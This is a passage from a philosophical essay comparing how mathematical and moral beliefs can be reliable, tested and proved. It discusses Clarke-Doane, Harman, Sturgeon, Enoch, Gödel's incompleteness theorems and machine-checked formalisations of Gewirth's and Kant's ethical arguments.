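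Leng recognises that nothing as neat as Hume's Principle connects particular moral facts with natural ones, but she argues that supervenience can play a similar role in morality. It seems to help a learner much less. A child who understands what numbers are can check a sum by counting. If she also understands that wrongness supervenes on natural facts, she knows that she must judge two exactly similar promises alike, but she could do that and still get both of them wrong.

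### Sensitive and safe beliefs

It is still unclear what would count as explaining why beliefs are reliable. Clarke-Doane considers two possibilities, showing that the beliefs are sensitive or showing that they are safe. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Your belief that a photo shows a cat is sensitive if you would not have held it had the photo shown a dog. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false one using the same method. A pupil who tosses a coin to decide whether 91 is prime, and concludes that it is not, is right, but his belief is not safe because the coin could easily have landed the other way.

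On the standard theory, any belief in a necessary truth, one that could not have been false, passes the sensitivity test. To judge what would have happened if 7 had not been prime, we consider the possible situations most like our own in which it is not prime. There are none, so any claim about what would have happened is trivially true. The belief that 7 is prime therefore passes, however someone came to hold it. Lewis accepted this consequence and called believing a necessary truth "an infallible method of being right". But the pupil with the coin passes too, so a teacher could learn nothing from the result.

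Many realists think that basic moral truths, which settle what makes an act right or wrong, are also necessary. If so, true beliefs about them pass the test just as easily. The test is more informative for beliefs about particular acts. If it had been all right for the woman to break her promise, something else would have been different. Perhaps her friend would have told her not to come, and then people would have judged her differently. But this assumes that people were already right about what excuses a broken promise.

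Field and Street prefer to consider what we can imagine rather than what is possible. We can imagine that different acts are wrong, and evolution would still have given us the same moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane replies that beliefs about rocks fail this test too. If particles arranged in the shape of a rock did not make up a rock, as some philosophers think, we would still believe in rocks.

Safety is a better test of learning. Beliefs fail it if either the facts or the beliefs could easily have been different while the other stayed the same. Necessary facts could not have been different, so beliefs about them fail only if people could easily have come to believe something else.

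Here Street's history helps the realist. Creatures who thought it good to kill their offspring would have left few descendants, so people were more or less bound to think it bad. Let p be the claim that it is bad, and suppose that p is true. Since p is necessary, its probability is 1. If the probability that people believe p is close to 1 as well, then

Pr(p and people believe p) ≈ 1

and it is hardly a matter of luck that they are right.

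The same reasoning is much weaker for most other moral beliefs. Evolution may have made parents certain to value their children, but it is unlikely to have settled whether a neighbour's illness excuses a broken promise. Clarke-Doane concedes that a culture's history could undermine its people's moral beliefs by showing that they might easily have had different ones. Mathematics has a similar problem beyond simple sums, since many different theories imply that 1 + 1 = 2. Clarke-Doane suggests that people can safely reason from simple beliefs to the theory that best organises them. Other philosophers hold that every consistent mathematical theory is true of something, so mathematicians could hardly have gone wrong.

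According to Clarke-Doane's principle of Modal Security, information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. If he is right, Street and Joyce cannot undermine our moral beliefs just by showing that moral truth played no part in how we came to hold them.

He tests the principle on an imaginary machine that sorts sentences of logic into valid and invalid. You have accepted its last five verdicts, all "valid", when someone you trust tells you that it was stuck on that verdict. Your beliefs may be necessary truths, and the machine could not easily have given any other verdict on those sentences, yet you should clearly stop trusting it. Clarke-Doane replies that the machine could easily have met an invalid sentence next and called it valid, so beliefs formed by relying on it are not safe. This defends the principle, but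 it should worry a moral realist, because a conscience fixed by natural selection might be stuck in the same way, right about killing one's own children but wrong about how to treat strangers.

The principle also seems to allow astrological beliefs. Suppose that astrologers were bound to hold their basic beliefs, and that those beliefs would be necessary truths if true. Then, if the beliefs are true, the astrologers could not easily have been mistaken. Clarke-Doane suggests that the mistake was to grant that the astrologers' beliefs were true and justified. Field grants this to mathematicians, and Street grants it to moral realists, because each wants to show that the beliefs face a problem even then. A realist who solves that problem has shown only that her beliefs are safe if they are true, and she still needs a reason to think that they are.

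## Does science test mathematics but not morality?

Science might supply such a reason for mathematics. Engineers use arithmetic to design bridges, and astronomers use calculus to predict eclipses. If the bridges stand and the eclipses arrive on time, perhaps these results also test the mathematics. Mathematics would then have indirect perceptual ground truth, since anyone can observe what people use it to predict. Morality seems to have no such connection with observation.

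### The proton and the cat

Gilbert Harman drew this contrast in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of his 1977 book. He starts with a doctor who can save either one badly injured patient or five others. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle that we should always choose five survivors over one. But the same principle would require a surgeon to cut up a healthy man in Room 306 and share his organs among five dying patients, and Harman thinks the surgeon must not do it. People therefore test moral principles against their own reactions to imagined cases. Harman wanted to know whether they could also test them against the world.

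Harman accepted that people can, in a sense, see that something is wrong. Someone who turns a corner and finds children setting fire to a cat does not need to work out that this is wrong. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may think at once, "There goes a proton." Both judgements depend on what the observer already believes, but Harman thought that different things explain them. To explain the physicist's thought, it is reasonable to assume that a proton really did make the trail. To explain the passer-by's thought, we need to mention the children, the petrol, the cat and her moral upbringing. Adding that the act really was wrong does not seem to improve the explanation.

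Harman argued that even if the children burned the cat precisely because it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, whether or not the belief was true.

Numbers, like moral facts, cannot affect anyone's eyes. But scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so Harman concluded that observations support mathematics indirectly. He thought scientists never need a purely moral assumption to explain what they observe.

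Harman did not think this proved that there are no moral facts. He noted that we can have evidence for facts about the average American, even though those facts never explain what we observe about a particular American.

### The indispensability argument

Harman's remark about mathematics is a short version of an argument that philosophers credit to W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* sets it out roughly as follows:

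1. We ought to believe in all and only the things that are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
2. Mathematical objects, such as numbers and sets, are indispensable to those theories.
3. So we ought to believe in mathematical objects.

The word "only" reflects Quine's naturalism, the view that science is our best guide to what exists. The word "all" reflects his holism, the view that evidence supports a theory as a whole. On this view, if observations of the planets confirm a theory of gravity, they also confirm the calculus that physicists use to state it. This would give people a reason to believe mathematics, but it would not explain how they came to be reliable about it.

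Something is dispensable only if scientists could do without it and still have an attractive theory, one that is reasonably simple and explains what it should. Logicians have a general method for removing any kind of object from a theory, but the result may be useless, so an object can be removable and still be indispensable.

Some philosophers base the argument specifically on the role of mathematics in explanation. Certain North American cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and some biologists think they evolved these cycles because prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators and competitors. A predator whose population peaks every 4 years could be at its peak every time a 12-year cicada emerged, but would coincide with a 13-year cicada only once every 52 years. Alan Baker argues that a fact about prime numbers is therefore part of the explanation. His critics suspect that the numbers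 only represent biological facts, and that those facts are the real explanation.

### Physics without numbers

Hartry Field denies that science needs mathematical objects. He first explains how mathematics could be useful without being true. It only has to be conservative, meaning that adding it to a theory that mentions no mathematical objects yields no new conclusions about the physical world. For example, the person hiding from the lions can use 1 + 1 = 2 to conclude that there are two, but she could have reached the same conclusion by logic alone, so arithmetic only saves her time.

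Field then tried to show that physicists could state their theories without numbers. He rewrote a large part of Newton's theory of gravity using relations among points, such as one point lying between two others. He wanted to improve physicists' explanations as well as remove the numbers. A mathematical function may help to explain why the moon orbits the earth, but it does not push or pull the moon. Field thought such explanations looked "rather like magic" unless physicists could replace them with ones that mention only physical things.

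Newton's theory of gravity is a small part of physics, and nobody has done the same for the rest. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) doubts that doing so would help much. Particle physicists describe charged particles using "internal spaces" attached to the points of ordinary space and time. He cannot see why reliable beliefs about those spaces would be easier to explain than reliable beliefs about numbers.

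Other philosophers think Field took on more work than he needed to. In *Should the Mathematical Fictionalist be a Moral Fictionalist too*, Leng contrasts his "hard road" with the "easy road" that she and others prefer. They accept that scientists may need mathematics, but deny that this obliges anyone to believe in numbers.

### The bridge that fell

Suppose an engineer designs a light footbridge that hangs from two cables, one along each side. Each cable can hold 3,000 kg. She expects at most 60 people with an average weight of 70 kg, which makes 4,200 kg, or 2,100 kg per cable. On opening day, 60 people walk onto the bridge and a cable snaps.

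The investigators will check her sums and whether the cable was as strong as its maker claimed. They may discover that the crowd moved to one side to watch a boat, so that one cable carried three quarters of the load, or 3,150 kg. But they will never conclude that half of 4,200 is not 2,100. Chemists treat arithmetic the same way. When a litre of alcohol and a litre of water make slightly less than two litres of mixture, they infer that the volumes of different liquids do not simply add up.

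Elliott Sober's objection to the indispensability argument explains why such cases do not test arithmetic. An observation supports a hypothesis by favouring it over a competitor. The snapped cable favours the hypothesis that the load was uneven over the hypothesis that it was even, but the investigators use the same arithmetic to work out what each hypothesis predicts. The collapse therefore cannot count against arithmetic, and the bridge's survival would not have counted for it.

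Penelope Maddy adds that scientists do not believe everything they rely on. When they analyse waves, for example, they often assume that the water is infinitely deep. Clarke-Doane points out that they also treat mathematics differently from the rest of a theory. Physicists introduce a new function without hesitation, but they demand evidence for a new particle.

Quine could reply that people protect arithmetic because so much else depends on it, but would give it up if they had to. Perhaps they would, but if investigators always blame something else when a bridge falls, the collapse is a weak test of arithmetic.

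The collapse can still be a good test of the engineer. If she had worked out half of 4,200 as 1,200 and ordered weaker cables, someone would have traced the collapse to her mistake. A learner who calculates badly can discover the mistake from its physical results, even if those results never test arithmetic itself, and this is the correction a learner needs.

### Mathematics that nobody uses

Much of mathematics has no support from practical applications such as building bridges. The axiom of replacement, a standard axiom of set theory, states roughly that if a rule assigns something to each member of a set, the things it assigns also form a set. Mathematicians use it to prove that there are extremely large infinite sets, and scientists almost certainly do not need it. Quine called the higher reaches of set theory "mathematical recreation" and denied that we should believe in the objects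 they describe.

The physicist Sean Carroll takes a similar view. He treats unapplied mathematics as claims about what follows from certain axioms. Clarke-Doane objects that whether some axioms are consistent would then also depend on which further axioms we accept. Physicists need an answer that doesn't depend on that choice, because an inconsistent theory implies every prediction, so no experiment could confirm it.

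Set theorists seem no worse than applied mathematicians at finding mistakes in one another's arguments. If so, something other than observation must keep them reliable about what follows from their axioms, and the most obvious candidate is proof.

### Sturgeon's moral explanations

Nicholas Sturgeon rejected the other half of Harman's contrast, holding that moral facts often help to explain what people do and believe. His test, as given in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), is that if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining some fact, the fact would still have been true had the assumption been false.

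If the children had not been doing wrong, the passer-by would probably not have thought they were, because they would have had to be doing something else, such as stroking the cat. Sturgeon argues in the same way that if slavery had been a less terrible institution, the people it enslaved would have suffered less and the American anti-slavery movement would probably have grown more slowly.

Harman may have wanted a different comparison, in which the children do exactly what they did but it isn't wrong. The passer-by would then have judged them just as harshly. Sturgeon concedes this, but says the same is true of the physicist. If physics were so badly mistaken that vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still have thought he saw a proton.

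This reply underrates the physicist's ability to test his theory further, for example by putting a magnet beside the chamber and seeing whether the trail bends as predicted. If he is badly wrong about protons, he should eventually make a prediction that fails. A man who thinks slavery is acceptable need never make a failed prediction. He can accept everything historians report about suffering, revolts and growing public sympathy, and he could have predicted the rise of the anti-slavery movement as accurately as any abolitionist. Historians could refute him if he also believed that enslaved people were content, but that would only correct his mistake about how they felt.

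One may also suspect that suffering explains the movement against slavery and that the badness of slavery adds nothing to the explanation. Saying that badness causes nothing is not enough to establish this, because numbers cause nothing either. But Clarke-Doane notes that Sturgeon's cases can usually be explained in non-moral terms, while there is often no attractive way to explain something in physics without mathematics.

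If moral claims did support predictions, people could use them as evidence about the world. Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, observes that they do not seem to count as evidence against science. Nobody rejects a result in genetics because it conflicts with a moral conviction. Diggin, in *Ethical Evidence*, argues that ethical claims can sometimes support empirical conclusions. For instance, if a trustworthy friend tells someone that a surgeon acted wrongly, she may reasonably infer that the surgeon was careless or dishonest. But she can infer this only because she and her friend already agree about what surgeons ought to do. If the surgeon turned out to have been careful and honest, she would doubt her friend's report before she doubted that carelessness is wrong.

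### Enoch and the need to decide

Moral facts might be indispensable for something other than explanation. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), David Enoch argues that we need normative truths, meaning truths about what we ought to do or have reason to do, when we deliberate. When the woman with the sick neighbour thinks over her promise, she is trying to get the answer right. If she became convinced that no answer was better than any other, there would be little point in thinking about it.

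Enoch's argument, which he developed in a 2011 book, has the same shape as the one about mathematics:

1. If something is indispensable to a project that we cannot rationally give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. Deliberation is a project of this kind.
3. Normative truths that do not reduce to truths of any other kind are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are such truths.

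Explaining the world, like deliberating, is a project we cannot give up, and Enoch thinks this is why we are justified in believing in electrons. He challenges his opponents to say why explanation should justify belief in what it requires when deliberation does not. He has also argued, in *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics*, that he does not need Quine's holism, so Sober's and Maddy's objections to holism may not affect his argument.

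Nobody can explain much without inferring that the best explanation is true, so Enoch argues that people may rely on that kind of inference, which leads them to believe in electrons. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, finds no similar inference in deliberating. The woman decides what to do by thinking about her friend and her neighbour, not by inferring that whatever her deliberation presupposes must exist.

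This seems a good objection. Someone who deliberates may also have to assume that she is free to choose, and few people would accept that as evidence that she is free. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to repair the argument by moving it from deliberation to inquiry. She argues that creatures like us need to believe in normative facts to inquire successfully.

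Clarke-Doane questions whether deliberation needs normative truths at all. To decide whether to save a drowning child, you need to know that he is drowning and that you can reach him, but you do not also have to check that saving him would be good. This is plausible in the child's case, where there is hardly anything to decide. It is less plausible for the woman with the promise, who may know all the relevant facts and still wonder which matters more.

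Even if Enoch is right, he has shown only that the woman is justified in believing that there are some truths about what to do. She would have the same justification whether she ought to go or stay, so it cannot help her choose. Physicists, by contrast, can use experiments to choose between electrons and some rival particle.

### When a moral principle fails

Suppose she follows the rule "keep every promise" and goes to help her friend. While she is carrying boxes, her neighbour collapses and dies because nobody is there to call an ambulance. This looks like the moral equivalent of a fallen bridge, because anyone can observe the death and almost everyone would call it bad.

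But the cable snapped when the engineer's calculation implied that it would hold, whereas the rule about promises did not imply that the neighbour would live. To count his death against the rule, we have to judge that it was bad, and also that an outcome this bad makes it wrong to have kept the promise. Someone strict about promises could grieve for the neighbour and still think the woman did right, or blame his death on bad luck, much as the investigators blamed the crowd.

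We could try to avoid these judgements by agreeing on a measure in advance, such as the number of deaths. Observation could then show which rules lead to fewer deaths, as it shows which cables hold more weight. But we would need a moral judgement to choose the measure, and this one can go badly wrong. By this measure, the surgeon in Harman's example should kill the man in Room 306, because doing so leaves four more people alive.

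The engineer also wanted the bridge to stand, a goal that nobody can learn by observing the world. But her prediction failed regardless of what anyone wanted, and even a rival who had hoped the bridge would fall could see that she had misjudged the load. By contrast, a man who thinks the neighbour's death did not matter may have seen everything that happened, and further observation need not change his mind.

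## What a proof establishes, and whether moral claims can be proved

Observation may not persuade a man who thinks the neighbour's death did not matter, but perhaps an argument could. Arguments do persuade people in mathematics. Nobody can observe that there are infinitely many primes, but hardly anyone who follows the proof doubts it. James Rachels thought morality had nothing comparable. Clarke-Doane considers a natural reply, that Rachels has confused two senses of "proof". A mathematician proves a theorem by deducing it from axioms, and anyone can choose some moral claims as axioms and deduce others from them in the same way. Rachels therefore needs a reason to think that the mathematician's axioms are better.

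### Six lines about even numbers

A whole number is even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k. The table gives a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. All the letters stand for whole numbers, and adding whole numbers always gives a whole number.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 2 × m | Assumption that a is even |
| 2 | b = 2 × n | Assumption that b is even |
| 3 | a + b = (2 × m) + (2 × n) | Lines 1 and 2, replacing equals with equals |
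| 4 | (2 × m) + (2 × n) = 2 × (m + n) | Axiom: (x × y) + (x × z) = x × (y + z) |
| 5 | a + b = 2 × (m + n) | Lines 3 and 4, since things equal to the same thing are equal |
| 6 | a + b is even | Line 5 and the definition of "even", with m + n as k |

A clerk who had never heard of even numbers could check this proof. For line 4, she substitutes 2 for x, m for y and n for z in the axiom, then sees whether the result matches the line symbol for symbol. If someone changed "even" to "blue" throughout, she would do the same work and reach the same conclusion.

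She could also catch a mistake. Suppose someone tries to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is odd. He starts from a = (2 × m) + 1 and b = (2 × n) + 1, and writes a + b = (2 × (m + n)) + 1. No rule yields that line, so the clerk rejects it, even if she does not know that 3 + 5 = 8.

Mathematicians rarely write proofs out this fully, which is one reason mistakes sometimes reach print. But Ash and Clarke-Doane's *Intuition and Observation* explains why people treat formal proof as the final test of what follows. One of its examples is the four colour theorem, according to which any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof relies on so much computer calculation that nobody can survey it, yet almost nobody denies that the theorem follows.

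### Checking and searching

The clerk always finishes checking a proof, because it has a finite number of lines and she only has to compare each one with the axioms and the lines above it. Some systems have infinitely many axioms, but these follow patterns that she can recognise.

Someone looking for a proof may never finish. A machine could list every possible sequence of lines in order of length and check each in turn. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may run for ever, and nobody watching can tell whether the next sequence will be the proof. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns readers not to confuse a test for whether a sequence is a proof with a test for whether a statement is a theorem, since systems as powerful as formal arithmetic usually lack the second test. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no method can decide, for every statement of ordinary first-order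 logic, whether it is provable.

In some parts of mathematics, the search for a proof or disproof always ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, there is a method that settles every statement about adding whole numbers that doesn't involve multiplying them. Evenness needs only addition, since 2 × k is k + k, so a machine can use this method to settle the claim about even numbers.

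When the clerk accepts a proof, she has established that if the axioms are true, so is the theorem. She has not established the axioms. She can do the same for an argument about the woman who promised to help her friend move:

1. It is wrong to break a promise.
2. If the woman stays at home, she will break a promise.
3. So it is wrong for her to stay at home.

The clerk will accept this argument. She will also accept one that starts from the premise that it is wrong to leave a sick neighbour alone and concludes that it is wrong for the woman to go. She almost never accepts an invalid argument, but she cannot tell the woman which premise to believe. She can still show people when their beliefs conflict. Someone who accepts both premises and also thinks that at least one of the woman's choices must be all right has contradicted herself, and will have to give up at least one of those beliefs.

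### Arithmetical truths without proofs

Not every truth can be proved, even in arithmetic. In 1930 Kurt Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system that can handle a certain amount of elementary arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within the system. A system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial from its axioms.

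Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, which turned facts about proofs into facts about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly when no number codes a proof of G in the system. Suppose G did have a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system could carry out the check in its own arithmetic and derive that G has a proof. The system would then prove both G and its denial, which would make it inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof, and G is therefore true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that the system cannot refute G either. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser used a different sentence to show that consistency is enough.

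Mathematicians can always add G to the axioms and prove it in one line, so the theorem does not show that some truths are beyond any proof, as people often think. But the enlarged system has a new sentence of the same kind, and so will every further enlargement, as long as a machine can recognise the axioms. The standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, but if they are consistent, even they cannot prove some truths about whole numbers.

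Gödel's sentences are contrived, but there are more natural examples. One sequence starts with 4, written as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 gives 3³, or 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26. Writing 26 using powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next numbers are 60 and 83, and they keep growing for an astronomically long time. Yet Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence of this kind eventually falls to 0. He used methods stronger than the usual axioms of arithmetic, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the result cannot be proved from those axioms alone.

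This gives moral realists some comfort, because if some arithmetical truths do not follow from the accepted axioms, the lack of a proof does not show that a moral claim is untrue. But mathematicians accept the methods that Goodstein used, and nobody has found equally acceptable premises that settle what the woman should do. Her case may be more like the Continuum Hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms.

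Moral codes are also incomplete in a more ordinary sense than Gödel's. A rule about promises alone implies nothing about sick neighbours until someone adds a premise about them.

### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

The arguments about the woman are too short to persuade anyone who doubts their premises. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to build a much more persuasive argument from what every agent must accept. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he argued that all agents want their actions to succeed and generally need freedom and well-being for that. Each agent must therefore claim a right to both. Since she claims this right simply because she is an agent with purposes, she must accept that every other agent has it too. Gewirth called this conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency.

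Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated the argument into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. At first they proved only that each agent must claim the right for herself. In April 2019 they added a proof that she must also grant it to every other agent. Because Gewirth argues in the first person, they used David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "here", which they combined with a logic of obligation. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true no matter who says it, as "I am here now" seems to be.

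They took three premises from Gewirth. An agent regards her purposes as good, she regards whatever she needs for a good purpose as good, and she needs freedom and well-being for any purpose whatever. These were not enough, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added others:

- Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent.
- Every agent could have freedom and well-being, and could also lack them.
- If something is possible, and is good from an agent's point of view almost by definition, then it ought to come about.
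- If something ought to be so, then it also ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it cannot come about.

With these additions Isabelle accepted the proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) that an ordinary laptop can check all of it in under a second. They also used a program called Nitpick to look for an imaginary situation in which all the premises hold. It found one with two possible worlds and a single individual, so the premises do not contradict one another.

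The check supports an important claim of Gewirth's, that the step from "I have this right" to "every agent has it" is purely logical. In the formal version, the step requires no extra premise about treating people alike.

A critic can find plenty to dispute in what Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added to Gewirth's argument, which they did not set out to defend. The word "ought" enters with the premise about what is good from an agent's point of view. In their proof file, the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GewirthArgument*, they call this the weakest implicit premise they could come up with. They describe the obligation as instrumental: the agent ought to pursue her freedom and well-being because she needs them. A few lines later, the obligation is for everyone else not to interfere. Their symbol for obligation does not record who is obliged, which makes it easy to move from the first obligation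 to the second. A ruthless person could agree that she ought to protect her own freedom and deny that anyone else ought to respect it.

The premise about interference is also odd. Because it works in both directions, it implies that whenever a person cannot have well-being, somebody is interfering, even when the cause is an incurable illness. Isabelle still accepts the proof because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

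### Kant, lies and loans

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that they could will as a universal law. Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) added a version of this principle to a logic of obligation in Isabelle. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, as in "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan to get some easy money." The act is prohibited if the maxim would no longer achieve its goal once everybody acted on it. In this example, lenders would stop believing such promises, so the false promise is prohibited.

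While writing the axiom, Singh found that it leads to a contradiction if it covers maxims whose circumstances already include the act and the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The axiom therefore has to exclude such maxims, a restriction Singh had not seen discussed in the literature on Kant. Without it, one could prove anything, including that lying is both forbidden and allowed, because everything follows from a contradiction.

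With the axiom repaired, Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible, because a liar needs someone to believe the falsehood and a joker does not. The proof about lying also needs the factual premise that nobody will believe a falsehood if everyone utters it.

People still have to choose the maxim. Singh acknowledges that a man called John Doe who lies for money could pass the test by limiting his maxim to people with his name, presumably because there are too few John Does to damage trust. To block this, someone has to judge that a person's name is morally irrelevant.

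Olson (2026) developed a different logic for the same principle in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* and wrote out proofs for three examples. In one, Karli falsely promises to repay Jan so that she can afford to travel. One premise is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one. This is untrue as written, since people often make false promises and others go on lending. The premise also makes Kant's principle unnecessary. Karli's own lie would be enough to destroy everybody's trust, so her plan would defeat itself even if nobody imagined other people copying it. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

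Olson's treatment of permission has a further difficulty. It counts an act as permissible if no contradiction follows when the agent wills both her maxim and the corresponding universal law. A clerk can check a prohibition if somebody gives her a derivation of the contradiction. To confirm a permission, she would have to know that no such derivation exists, and by Church's result no method can establish this in every case.

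### A checked theorem with a faulty axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem (1944) is a piece of mathematics about choice. It concerns lotteries, which give each possible prize a probability. The axioms are conditions on a person's preferences:

- **Completeness:** she can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, she likes p at least as much as r.
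- **Continuity:** if she prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Independence:** if she prefers p to q, she still does after someone mixes each with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a way of assigning a number u(x), its utility, to each prize x so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

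EU(p) = Σ p(x) u(x)

In words, multiply each prize's utility by its probability and add up the results.

The proof gives no reason to think that a rational person ought to follow the axioms, though many people treat them as rules of rationality. Maurice Allais famously challenged the independence axiom with a pair of choices. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million, and independence rules out holding both preferences. The theorem is compatible with concluding either that these people are irrational or that the axiom is wrong.

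Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalised the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Its version of the continuity axiom requires only that q be no better than p and no worse than r, so q can be the same as p. Suppose someone prefers a car to a bicycle, and let p and q both be the car and r the bicycle. The axiom then implies that some gamble between the car and the bicycle is better than getting the car for certain. But independence implies that getting the car for certain is better than any such gamble. So nobody who prefers anything to anything else can satisfy both axioms.

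The usual version avoids this by requiring q to be strictly worse than p and strictly better than r. Lean cannot catch such a mistake if every step follows from the axioms as written. A program like Nitpick could miss it too, because a person who is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies Li's axioms.

### How much follows from what people accept

A machine can check a moral derivation exactly as it checks a mathematical one, so Rachels cannot base his contrast between the two subjects on logic. If they differ, they differ in their starting points and in how much follows from the ones people agree on. Mathematicians can derive all of ordinary mathematics from a short list of axioms that most of them are content to use. But the moral claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as that burning babies for fun is wrong, settle few of the questions people argue about. To derive a verdict on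 the broken promise, someone has to add a premise about how much a neighbour's illness matters, and anyone who dislikes the verdict can reject that premise.

Clarke-Doane points out that the easiest mathematical claims do not settle much either. A person can agree that 7 is prime and still deny that every whole number has another after it, as the mathematician Edward Nelson did. Clarke-Doane also observes that mathematicians are overwhelmingly concerned with what follows from various axioms, and that very few seem to have serious views about which axioms are true. A mathematician may therefore be satisfied with an answer that begins "if these axioms hold". But the woman with the sick neighbour has to decide whether to go, and learning that she should go if promises always come first does not help her much.

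## Informal proof and the community that checks it

For most of history, mathematicians published informal proofs rather than the kind the clerk checked in the example about even numbers. Other mathematicians read these proofs, and later ones built on the theorems that nobody had found fault with. Moral philosophers also publish arguments for other experts to criticise. If expert readers made mathematics reliable, Rachels's remark that mathematics has proofs distinguishes it from moral philosophy less clearly than it seems to.

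### What makes an informal argument a proof?

The argument that no finite list contains every prime assumes without proof that some prime divides the number it constructs. A reader can fill this gap by noting that the number's smallest divisor above 1 must be prime, because otherwise it would have a smaller divisor above 1, which would also divide the number. Research papers leave out far more. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe mathematicians' proofs as often incomplete, dependent on what the community already understands, and quite often "peppered with small mistakes".

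The philosopher Jody Azzouni argues in *The Derivation-Indicator View of Mathematical Practice* (2004) that an informal proof indicates a formal one, which he calls a derivation, even if nobody writes the derivation down. He wanted to explain why mathematicians agree so much when nobody forces them to. On his view, two readers who disagree about a proof are disagreeing about whether a derivation exists, and they can spell out the doubtful part in increasing detail until one of them concedes.

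Ash and Clarke-Doane also describe informal proofs as arguments that convince experts that a formal proof exists, though they deny that these arguments are generally outlines of one. They support this description with the case of the Continuum Hypothesis. Once logicians had shown that no formal proof from the standard axioms could settle it, mathematicians concluded that looking for an informal one was hopeless too. That conclusion makes sense only if an informal proof implies that a formal one exists. It is less clear how readers can tell that a formal proof exists when nobody has seen it. Ash and Clarke-Doane call this a good question and set it aside.

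Other writers start with the readers. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis compared a new proof to a message. Colleagues hear it, retell it in their own words, use the result and connect it with other results, and if it survives all this they come to believe it. The three doubted that people could trust proofs about computer programs in this way, because those proofs were so long and dull that nobody would read them. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil is stricter with authors. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012), she writes that an argument is a proof only "if I can readily convince my audience", and that the work of convincing them falls to the author.

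William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, thought that people are usually poor at checking whether a proof is formally correct but good at sensing where it might be weak. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he credited the reliability of mathematics mainly to people thinking hard about ideas. Yehuda Rav, in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), imagined a machine, Pythiagora, that instantly tells anyone whether a conjecture is true. He argued that it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians learn methods and concepts from proofs and would no longer have a reason to look for them.

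Pythiagora would be an excellent teacher for a learner who only needed to know which answers were wrong, so Rav's argument doesn't show that readers make mathematics reliable, though he may well be right about what mathematicians want from a proof. The accounts conflict more directly when experts accept an argument that no derivation could match. If acceptance alone made an argument a proof, this one would have been a proof until somebody objected. Mathematicians instead say it was wrong all along, which favours Azzouni. They also seem willing to trust a derivation that nobody yet understands. When a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as computer code in November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* expected mathematicians to accept it once others had verified the code, before anybody fully understood it.

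Still, Azzouni's account explains what a mistake is, and not how people find one. For that, mathematicians have mostly depended on readers.

### How carefully do mathematicians read?

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument in undergraduate calculus. It starts from a rule that every calculus student learns:

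∫ xᵏ dx = xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) + c

The rule fails when k is −1, because the denominator is then 0. With a suitable choice of constant, the right-hand side becomes (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), which approaches ln x, the natural logarithm of x, as k approaches −1. The conclusion drawn from this limit is that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant.

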